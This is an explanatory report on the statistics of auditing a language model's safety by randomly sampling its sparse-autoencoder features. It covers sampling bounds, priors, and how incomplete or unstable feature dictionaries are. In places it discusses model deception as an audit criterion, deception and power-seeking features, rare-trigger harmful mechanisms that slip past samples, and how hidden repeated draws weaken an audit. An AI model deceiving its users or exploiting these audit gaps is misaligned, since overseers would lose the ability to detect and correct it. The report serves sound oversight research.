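# What Random Sampling of a Neural Network's Features Can Guarantee About Its Safety

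## What a feature audit inspects and what it should prove

A feature audit is an inspection of a neural network's internal workings that aims to establish whether the network is safe to use. Most safety testing examines a model's answers to prompts rather than the parts that produce them. Feature auditing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. A large language model has too many parts for anyone to carefully describe them all and validate the descriptions, so an auditor may examine a random sample and reason from it to the rest.

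### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given input are its activations, and they form a vector with one coordinate per neuron. A language model computes a new set of activations for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

Neurons make poor units to inspect because a single neuron can respond to so many unrelated things that no inspector can say what it is for. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network whose activity they take to represent one property of the input or one step of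 the computation. This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that a satisfactory one is hard to give and works with several candidates.

A layer can hold more features than it has neurons because the features' directions don't have to be at right angles. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, which represent Arabic script, legal language and mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The features can have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Arabic, (−0.5, 0.87) for legal language and (−0.5, −0.87) for the bridge. A later layer computes a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction (multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results) and replacing any negative total with zero.

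An Arabic poem puts the activations at (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, as they should. An Arabic contract activates two features at once, and their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readings are then 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the later layer receives the right two features at half their strength. An Arabic contract about the Golden Gate Bridge activates all three features, their directions cancel to (0, 0), and every reading is zero. This interference does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active and they seldom occur together. The first neuron responds to all three features, so an inspector who looked only at that neuron would find the same sort of jumble that Bricken and colleagues found.

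Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store more of them, despite the resulting interference. Elhage and colleagues left open how much of this carries over to full-sized models.

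### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

To inspect features, an auditor first needs a list of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large list. That list is the dictionary. For an activation vector x and a dictionary of F features, the SAE produces the approximation

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

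where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is on this input, and b is a constant offset. One half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the activities fᵢ(x) with a weighted sum for each feature, setting negative results to zero. The other half, the decoder, holds the directions and adds them up. During training, the SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. The right-hand term penalizes total feature activity, which pushes most activities to zero. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, so a higher value gives fewer active features for each input but a worse fit. Without the penalty, the problem would have no useful answer, because a dictionary with more directions than the layer has neurons can reproduce the same activations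 in infinitely many ways.

Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained remainder is activity that no feature in the dictionary accounts for.

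Features seldom act alone. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one computation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) started from a feature that is active inside parentheses and predicts the closing one, then looked for the features in earlier layers that activate it. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed features one at a time to see which ones the answer "Sacramento" depended on. The five that mattered most represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. None of these features contains the answer, which the model reaches only by combining them. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the answer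 still depended on the Bryant and Lakers features but hardly on the California and Los Angeles ones. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and other prompts gave less clear results.

### Checking every feature, or a sample of them

Output testing cannot rule out bad behaviour on inputs the testers did not think of, however many prompts they try. Olah's 2021 research prompt *Interpretability* set the goal of understanding networks well enough for auditors to catch safety problems that nobody had anticipated. Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, proposed doing this by listing every feature in a model. If researchers could do that, they could make statements about "every feature" that would in a sense cover all of the model's behaviour, including on inputs nobody has tried. The proposal became known as enumerative safety, a term that Cunningham and colleagues trace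 to that work.

Supporters of enumerating a model's features have always presented the method as unfinished. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wants to be able to claim that a model will never lie, but notes that machine learning normally deals in averages rather than worst cases and calls enumeration "a vague, highly speculative idea". Outside critics go further. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* cites more than a decade of research and questions whether detailed knowledge of mechanisms will lead to practical safety. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have also had a run of disappointing results. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reconcile these with the successes by arguing that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but strong tools for discovering unexpected ones. This argument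 favours using SAEs to audit for unanticipated problems. But enumeration requires a tool that misses nothing, and a tool that finds many unexpected concepts can still miss some.

The number of features is the more immediate obstacle. Templeton and colleagues had too many to inspect exhaustively, so they used targeted prompts to find interesting ones. Random sampling is another way to avoid inspecting every feature. The auditor draws features at random, examines each one closely and uses probability theory to bound how many harmful ones the rest of the list can contain. Researchers already sample features for less ambitious purposes. For example, Bricken and colleagues scored a random set by hand to learn how interpretable the typical feature was.

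Even when a language model can label every feature, an auditor has reason to sample, because finding out what a feature makes the model do requires slower tests. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that a language model could write explanations for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for $1,300, where earlier methods cost around $200,000. But these explanations are based on the text on which a feature is active, so they describe what the feature responds to and not how it affects the model's behavior.

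This report uses one hypothetical audit as an example throughout. An auditor has a dictionary of 2,000,000 features, draws 3,000 of them at random and finds all 3,000 harmless. The sample covers 0.15% of the dictionary and leaves 1,997,000 features unexamined. We call a sample clean if, as here, the check flagged no harmful feature in it. The auditor states bounds at 95% confidence, which means the procedure gives a false bound in at most one audit out of twenty.

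### What counts as a harmful feature

"Harmless" in that example has no meaning until the auditor defines "harmful". Representing something bad is not enough to make a feature harmful, since any model that can follow a detective novel or recognise a phishing email has to represent deception somehow. When Elhage and colleagues proposed enumerating features, they expected any model of the world to represent unsavoury behaviour. They thought it might be feasible to show that deception features take no part in certain circuits, but did not hope to show that such features are absent. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and insecure code in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into this, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

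Topic labels also include features that an auditor would want a model to keep. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) used a language model to sort features into safety-relevant and other, based on short explanations of them. The instructions listed refusals and moral judgement alongside violence, deception and privacy leaks. That list is sensible for finding the parts of a model that bear on safety, but an audit that used it as a definition of harm would fail a model for being able to refuse.

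A feature's effect on the model's output is a better guide than the topic it responds to, and the two can differ. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on text about gender disparities in the professions, and whose label suggests awareness of bias. When they forced it to five times its highest observed activity, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with "she" and went on to discuss nursing as a historically female profession. When they did the same with the insecure-code feature, the model wrote a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw, into a program it otherwise wrote correctly.

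These experiments show that features can drive behaviour, but not that they do so at the strengths that occur in ordinary use. If the criterion were "would cause harm when amplified fivefold", probably every capable model would fail. A criterion restricted to ordinary use would be too lenient, because it would pass a mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger. The auditor has to choose a criterion between these two and specify the behaviour, the range of inputs and the size of effect that count. In what follows, a harmful feature is one that meets a criterion, fixed before the audit, for rejecting the model. In the running example, the criterion might be that the feature makes the model deceive its users on some specified range of inputs, at strengths the feature reaches without outside interference. Even then, the verdict applies to the feature together with the circuits it feeds, since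 a model may use the same deception feature both to spot a fraud and to commit one.

The criterion has to be fixed before the sample is drawn because every bound from a random sample is a statement about K, the number of the 2,000,000 features that meet the criterion. Once the criterion is fixed, K is a definite number, even though nobody knows it. An auditor who finds a strange feature in the sample and then decides that features of that kind are acceptable has changed K based on the sample, and the stated confidence no longer applies. This is tempting because most features that look alarming do have an innocent interpretation.

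### Three claims an audit might make

The weakest conclusion an audit might draw is that few listed features are harmful, meaning that K is at most some small share of the dictionary. Random sampling is well suited to claims of this form. A stronger conclusion is that no listed feature is harmful, or K = 0. A clean sample of 3,000 can't establish this on its own, because it is also consistent with K = 1 or K = 50. The stronger claim needs either a full inspection or some further reason to think that harmful features never come in small numbers.

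The public and regulators care whether the model will behave harmfully, and no value of K settles that. A model with K = 0 may still do harm through a feature that the dictionary lacks, and a model with K = 5 may never do harm in practice if its users never supply the inputs on which those five features matter. Most of the difficulty in a sampling audit is in getting from the claim that K is small, which the statistics can support, to the claim that the model will not behave harmfully.

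### From the sample to safety

An auditor who wants to argue all the way from 3,000 harmless features to a safe model relies on five assumptions.

1. The list is complete. Nothing outside the dictionary can enter the sample, so a mechanism in the unexplained remainder escapes however many features the auditor draws.
2. The draw is fair. Every listed feature has a known chance of selection, and neither the auditor nor the developer can steer the choice.
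3. The check is reliable. If it sometimes passes harmful features, a clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks.
4. The harm per feature is limited. "Few" reassures only if a few features cannot do much damage. In the discussion under *Sparsify* (2024), a research agenda by Lee Sharkey, one suggestion is that an audit for deception might need to explain only 0.0001% of a network. The figure is a guess, but the same share of the example dictionary is two features.
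5. Harmless features do not combine into harmful circuits. The Sacramento answer came out of features for a player, a team, a city, a state and the idea of a capital, and a check that takes features one at a time could pass every member of a circuit whose joint result it would have flagged.

The fair draw and the reliable check are enough to support the claim, based on the sample, that few features in the dictionary are harmful. Extending that claim to the model's behaviour also requires the other three, and a larger sample doesn't help establish them. An auditor who draws 30,000 features instead of 3,000 gets a tighter bound on K but learns no more about what is missing from the dictionary.

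## How much a clean random sample rules out

Suppose the dictionary is complete, the check never errs, and every feature is equally likely to be selected. A clean sample can then mislead the auditor only if the 3,000 features drawn happen to miss every harmful one. The auditor can calculate the chance of such a miss for any given number of harmful features. If that chance is very small, a clean sample makes that number implausible.

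### The rule of three

Let p be the share of the dictionary that is harmful. One random draw picks a harmless feature with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all pick harmless features with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises, and the upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A share above the bound is still possible, but it would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty.

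Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it became known in medicine through a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the true rate ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

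The approximation is good even for small samples. For n = 20, it gives 15%, and the exact value is 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, reports the 13.9% limit for an evaluator that wrongly admitted none of 20 test components. The evaluator passed because this limit was below the 20% tolerance set in advance. The paper adds that the result holds only for the kinds of components sampled and does not mean that the evaluator has no false positives.

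In the running example, where all 3,000 sampled features were harmless, the formula gives p = 0.0998%. The auditor therefore still has to allow for up to 1,996 harmful features among the 2,000,000, or 2,000 by the rule of three.

The formula for p doesn't include the size of the dictionary. In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, a paper on sample sizes for election audits, Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007) compare this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand. A handful is equally likely to contain one whether it comes from a cup or a beach. But the number of harmful features that the bound allows does grow with the dictionary. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. If the auditor drew the 3,000 features from that dictionary and found none harmful, it could still contain up to about 34,000 harmful features.

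### Exact bounds and the effect of one harmful find

The calculation so far treats the draws as independent, which assumes the auditor returns each feature to the list before drawing the next. In practice, nobody would check the same feature twice. If K of the dictionary's N features are harmful, the first draw misses them with probability (N − K)/N, the second with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) if the first also missed, and so on. The chance that a sample of n features is clean is the product of the first n fractions.

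This product is a special case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes samples drawn without replacement. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, give the general formula. With X as the number of harmful features in the sample, it is

P(X = x) = C(K, x) · C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The upper bound after a clean sample is the largest whole number K for which P(X = 0) is at least 5%. In the running example that is 1,994, only two fewer than the bound for independent draws, because the sample is such a small part of the list. The difference matters more in very large audits. An auditor who checked all 2,000,000 features once would know K exactly, whereas 2,000,000 independent draws, with their many repeats, would still leave room for two harmful features.

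Both methods extend to samples that are not clean. Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for independent draws in 1934, and Bartroff and colleagues trace its hypergeometric counterpart to work by Konijn in 1973 and Buonaccorsi in 1987. To get an upper bound after x finds, the auditor looks for the value of p at which x or fewer finds would have a 5% chance. For one find the equation is

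(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and its solution is about 4.74/n. One harmful feature among the 3,000 would therefore raise the bound to 0.158%, or about 3,160 features. Two would raise it to about 6.30/n, or 4,200 features. Financial auditors look up the same figures in printed tables. In McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, a sample of 300 items gives an upper limit of 1.0% with no deviations, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two.

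One harmful feature in the sample is enough to decide the verdict, so the higher bound mainly helps whoever has to repair the model. Finding one in a sample of 3,000 suggests that the whole dictionary contains about 670 harmful features, but there could be several times as many.

Statisticians call these bounds exact because their error rate never exceeds the stated 5%, whatever the true share is. Many simpler approximations can have a higher error rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. Exact intervals are usually somewhat wider than approximate ones.

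### How many checks it takes to catch a few harmful features

A bound of 1,994 is of little comfort if ten harmful features would be enough to make the model dangerous. An auditor with that worry can ask instead how likely a sample is to include at least one of k harmful features. Each of them escapes the draw with probability 1 − n/N. When k is small compared with N, the escapes are nearly independent, so

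P(at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

*vVote* (2014), which describes a verifiable voting system, uses the same approximation for fraudulent ballots. Setting the probability to 95% and solving for n gives a sample size of N·(1 − 0.05^(1/k)). Aslam and colleagues prove that this sample is always large enough. They also give a tighter formula, which replaces N with N − (k − 1)/2 and, at 95% confidence, exceeds the minimum sample size by at most three. The table applies these formulas to the dictionary of 2,000,000 features.

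| Harmful features in the dictionary | Chance that 3,000 checks include at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Share of the dictionary checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 1,900,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 518,000 | 26% |
| 100 | 14% | 59,000 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 6,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 3,000 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 600 | 0.03% |

Sampling works very well against harmful features that number in the thousands, but a 95% chance of finding a single one requires checking 95% of the list. Election auditors face the same limit, and Aslam and colleagues say that finding out whether any fraud at all occurred would mean testing everything. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, reach a similar conclusion about spot checks of private datasets. When auditors inspect a tenth of the items, they catch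 at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a lone bad item only 10% of the time.

A clean sample can be weak evidence when a small number of errors matters, as in a close election. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) considers a contest with a margin of 71 votes, where an error rate of 0.02% could change the outcome. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 ballots would still show no errors 81% of the time, and a sample of 2,000 would show none 67% of the time. In the running example, a clean sample is even weaker evidence against the presence of 50 harmful features, because a dictionary that contained 50 would produce a clean sample of 3,000 about 93% of the time.

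The same arithmetic applies to tests of a model's outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any cap on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harmful outputs is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Counting borderline outputs as harmful raises the model's rate of harm, possibly enough for the test to detect it. A feature auditor could likewise count borderline features as harmful, as long as the criterion is not so broad that every capable model fails.

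These figures assume uniform sampling, in which a trivial feature is as likely to be drawn as a dangerous one. An auditor who knew in advance which features matter most could sample those more often.

### What "95% confidence" refers to

The 95% describes the auditor's procedure, not the model. Bartroff and colleagues define a 95% confidence set by requiring the stated range to contain K with at least 95% probability for every possible value of K. Here K is fixed and the sample varies. If the dictionary has more than 1,994 harmful features, the auditor has less than a 5% chance of drawing the clean sample that leads to the false statement "at most 1,994".

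The chance that a model with a clean sample is below the bound depends on which models are audited, so it need not be 95%. If a regulator audited 1,000 models, each with 2,500 harmful features, about 23 would produce clean samples, and the regulator would report that each of those 23 had at most 1,994 harmful features. Every one of those reports would be false, even though the procedure would have met its guarantee by erring in only 2.3% of audits.

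The bound is an upper limit on K, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that when regulators use the rule of three, a side effect nobody has observed can end up with a higher stated frequency than its real one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a case where overstating a risk was harmful. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while a best estimate of that rate, based partly on expert advice, put it at 5.3%. An auditor who used an upper bound on false alarms to dismiss a flagged feature would make the same mistake.

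The guarantee also depends on the auditor choosing the method before seeing any results. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, while a two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end. With zero finds the lower end is zero and cannot be wrong, so a two-sided "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Its upper end is about 3.69/n, or 2,460 features in the running example. An auditor may prefer the lower one-sided figure, but has to choose it before knowing that the sample is clean. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, dropped a rule that made this kind of switch in 2007 because it let the coverage fall below 95% for some true values.

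The sample size also needs to be fixed in advance, because an auditor who can keep extending the sample gets several chances to pass the model and can stop at the first success. Suppose an auditor will tolerate a harmful share of up to 0.1%, checks 3,000 features and finds one harmful one. Finding none would have brought the upper bound down to about 0.1%, but so would finding one in 4,740 checks or two in 6,300, so the auditor could carry on. If the true share is just above 0.1%, the auditor already had a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model at 3,000 checks. The option of one extension raises that chance to 7.6%, two extensions raise it to 9.4% and three to 10.8%. An auditor who had settled on 4,740 checks from the start would have kept it at 5%.

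Stopping early is less of a problem when every feature checked so far has been harmless. If the auditor runs out of money after 2,000 clean checks, the bound of 3/2,000 still holds, provided that the auditor would have failed the model on finding a harmful feature. Decision Science News, a blog, simulated inspections that stop halfway to the first defect and found that almost all the upper bounds were above the true rate. Methods designed for early stopping also let an auditor look at the results along the way without exceeding the 5% error rate.

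Secretly repeating the draw weakens the guarantee much more. Karamuk and colleagues consider a dataset of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, whose owner must reveal a random tenth. An honest draw misses all ten bad items with probability 0.35. If the owner can make five draws and show only the best, the probability rises to 0.88. In the feature audit, five hidden draws would raise a 5% chance of a misleading clean sample to about 23%. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the owner register a coded fingerprint of every item under an agreed name before a public source of randomness picks the sample.

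### The Bayesian reading of a clean sample

Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know how likely it is to contain harmful features. Bayes' rule can provide this probability, which a confidence level can't, but it requires a prior, meaning a probability for each possible value of K before the draw. The rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the observed result's probabilities under each hypothesis.

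Suppose a model has either no harmful feature or exactly one, and a random sample covers 3,000 of its 2,000,000 features. The sample is certain to be clean if there is no harmful feature, and has a probability of 1 − 3,000/2,000,000, or 0.9985, of being clean if there is one. A clean sample therefore multiplies the odds that the model has a harmful feature by 0.9985. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would lower their probability of a harmful feature from 50% to 49.96%, so they would learn almost nothing from the 3,000 checks.

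The same clean sample is much stronger evidence under a different prior. Suppose the person still gives a 50% probability to "none" but spreads the other 50% evenly over every number from 1 to 2,000,000. The clean sample then divides the odds of "some" by about 3,000, and the probability of "none" rises to 99.97%. Under this prior, a harmful model has a million harmful features on average, so a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include at least one. The value of a clean sample therefore depends heavily on how many harmful features a harmful model would have, and the sample provides little evidence about that.

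"Noninformative" priors, which statisticians often use to avoid such assumptions, can strongly affect the result when the count is zero. The most familiar is the uniform prior, which gives every value of K from 0 to N the same probability. After a clean sample, its 95% upper limit is almost the same as the rule of three. But the probability that no feature is harmful is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is only 0.15% in the running example, because the prior probability of "none" was one in two million. Winkler and colleagues object that the uniform prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which nobody believes in most real cases. They also show that the standard noninformative priors disagree with one another. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0% and 100%, gives an upper limit of about 1,280 harmful features, compared with 2,000 for the uniform prior. Priors even more concentrated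 at the extremes can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that it is better to state what is known openly in the prior. In their example, 167 patients had received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But an older agent had long caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they chose a prior with that average and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. This lowered the upper limit to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the earlier figure, although the prior had no more weight than data from 28 patients.

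That prior is defensible because it is based on long experience with a similar product and doesn't use the new data. A feature auditor would need comparable evidence, such as complete inspections, by the same criterion, of dictionaries for earlier models trained in much the same way. A developer's general confidence in its training methods would not be enough. Even a good record no longer supports such a prior if the new model differs in ways that could affect the number of harmful features, or if somebody had a motive to hide a few.

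Evidence about how harmful features arise could also justify a stronger prior. If experiments on models with known faults showed that a given kind of fault always leaves thousands of harmful features, an auditor could treat K as either zero or large for that kind of fault. A clean sample of 3,000 features would then be strong evidence that K is zero. If a fault might involve only a few features, the factor stays close to 0.9985 for each of them, so a reader who suspected such a fault before the audit has almost as much reason to suspect it afterwards.

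## Listing the features to sample from

The bound of 1,994 harmful features covers only the sampling frame, the list the auditor draws from, which here is the dictionary's 2,000,000 entries. A telephone poll likewise describes only people who have telephones, but pollsters can compare their frame with a census. Feature auditors have no complete list to check against, because the only lists of a network's features come from sparse autoencoders and similar methods. These lists vary with the size of the dictionary, the type of autoencoder and even the random numbers used to start its training.

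A list may omit some features, including harmful ones. Two lists may also divide the same activity into features differently, which changes K, the number of harmful features.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower features often replace one feature from the smaller dictionary, which is called feature splitting. One cause is that some properties take more than one direction to represent. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the names of the months form a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes the model's calendar predictions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) identifies 77 entries in one dictionary that respond to month names.

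A ring lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions are enough to reproduce every point on it. But the training penalty makes that solution expensive. A point at distance 1 from the centre, halfway between the two directions, needs an activity of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. A third direction pointing straight at it would need an activity of only 1. Training can therefore lower its loss by adding directions that the dictionary doesn't need for an exact reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for idealised features that fill a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, as long as the penalty is not too large. They also prove that if a feature spans d dimensions and the autoencoder can use only k of its directions at a time, with k less than d, the number of directions needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as

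(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a ring with one active direction, halving the error doubles this minimum. For a feature in three dimensions, it quadruples it.

A harmful mechanism with a single entry in the dictionary has a 0.15% chance of appearing in a random sample of 3,000 entries. If training splits it into 77 entries, the chance of drawing at least one of them rises to 11%. This helps only if the auditor can recognise the fragment, and each fragment may have too small an effect to meet the criterion for harm. Splitting harmless features lengthens the list, so the harmful share of entries falls even though the model is the same.

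In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases of a general one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general feature may then stay inactive on "lion", because the specific feature's direction can include the general one, which lets the autoencoder activate one feature instead of two. An auditor who draws the general feature sees a description that seems to cover every case, even though it has exceptions. If a feature for false statements had such a gap, the false statements that mattered most could be covered by a feature with an unrelated label.

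Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace absorption to the training objective. When concepts form a hierarchy, training can settle at a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error, and absorption is one such point. They also show that, in an idealised setting where the true features are known, a dictionary can reach almost zero reconstruction error without containing any of those features.

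Some evidence suggests that these problems lessen as dictionaries grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that a network has a definite set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary. A feature for words starting with "a" split as the dictionary grew, then returned at the largest sizes. This temporary loss did not occur when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest ones, so splitting may come largely from too strict a limit on the number of active features.

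If this theory also holds for the inner layers of chat models, auditors could hope to agree on a list of features. But it offers the least assurance about rare features, including harmful ones with rare triggers. The theorem guarantees that a dictionary of a given size will recover a feature only if that feature occurs more often, by some constant factor, than the combined total of all features too rare for that dictionary.

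### Dictionaries from different seeds

The random seed sets an autoencoder's initial weights and is unrelated to the network under audit. If dictionaries recorded a network's true features, changing the seed would make little difference. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders of 32,768 features with different seeds, using the same data in the same order, then paired each feature in one with its best counterpart in the other. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, and both cosines were at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

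Even by this fairly lenient standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an auditor sampling from the other dictionary could not have drawn it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They tuned several types of autoencoder for agreement between runs and reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features on Pythia 160M. The best types included TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each token. An average of 0.80 can still include a large minority of poor matches, and these were mostly among rare features.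 The average was 0.96 for the most frequently active group of features and 0.51 for the rarest.

Dictionaries can disagree even when no features are missing. In one artificial test, Song and colleagues gave the autoencoder 160 entries to represent 80 known features. Its entries matched the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other less well, at 0.77, because each could use the spare entries in several acceptable ways. When they gave it 80 entries for 800 features, the match with the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs fell to 0.60. An auditor who sees low agreement on a real model can't tell whether the dictionary has too many entries or too few.

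In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features in a typical dictionary reappeared in at least 95% of the others, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable group only to about 8%. Unstable features were active less often than stable ones and mostly responded to fragments of spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

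This is reassuring about the network's ordinary behavior, but a harmful feature that activates only on a rare trigger would also have little effect on average predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features lie in much the same region of activation space from run to run, although their individual directions differ. This region could be a better unit to audit than the features within it, since it at least reappears when someone repeats the training.

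An auditor could also merge dictionaries trained from several seeds and sample from the combined list. Each added dictionary would contribute new features, and there is no sign that this would stop soon. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell as they compared more dictionaries, but the curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero.

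### How much a dictionary leaves out

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so nobody can count the ones a dictionary lacks. To avoid this problem, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave each of four leading types of autoencoder a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries and the correct level of sparsity.

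When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none, though the others still explained about 67% of the variance. Finding no unsafe features in a sample from one of the weaker dictionaries would give no evidence about more than 2,900 of the 3,200 true features, even though the dictionary had the right number of entries.

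The team then tested whether the usual quality scores would reveal such a failure in a real language model. They trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. A language model could describe the resulting features almost as well as those of fully trained autoencoders (0.87 against 0.90), and single features identified concepts almost as well (0.69 against 0.72). The constrained autoencoders did slightly better on targeted edits to the model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72). High scores on these tests therefore can't show that a dictionary is a good sampling frame.

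The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than "random" suggests, because a cosine of 0.8 still lets training turn each direction by up to 37 degrees. With fixed random decoders, one common type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variance, against 85% after full training, and scores for factual edits were also clearly lower. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Their artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those of real networks, although the team expects more realistic data to make recovery harder.

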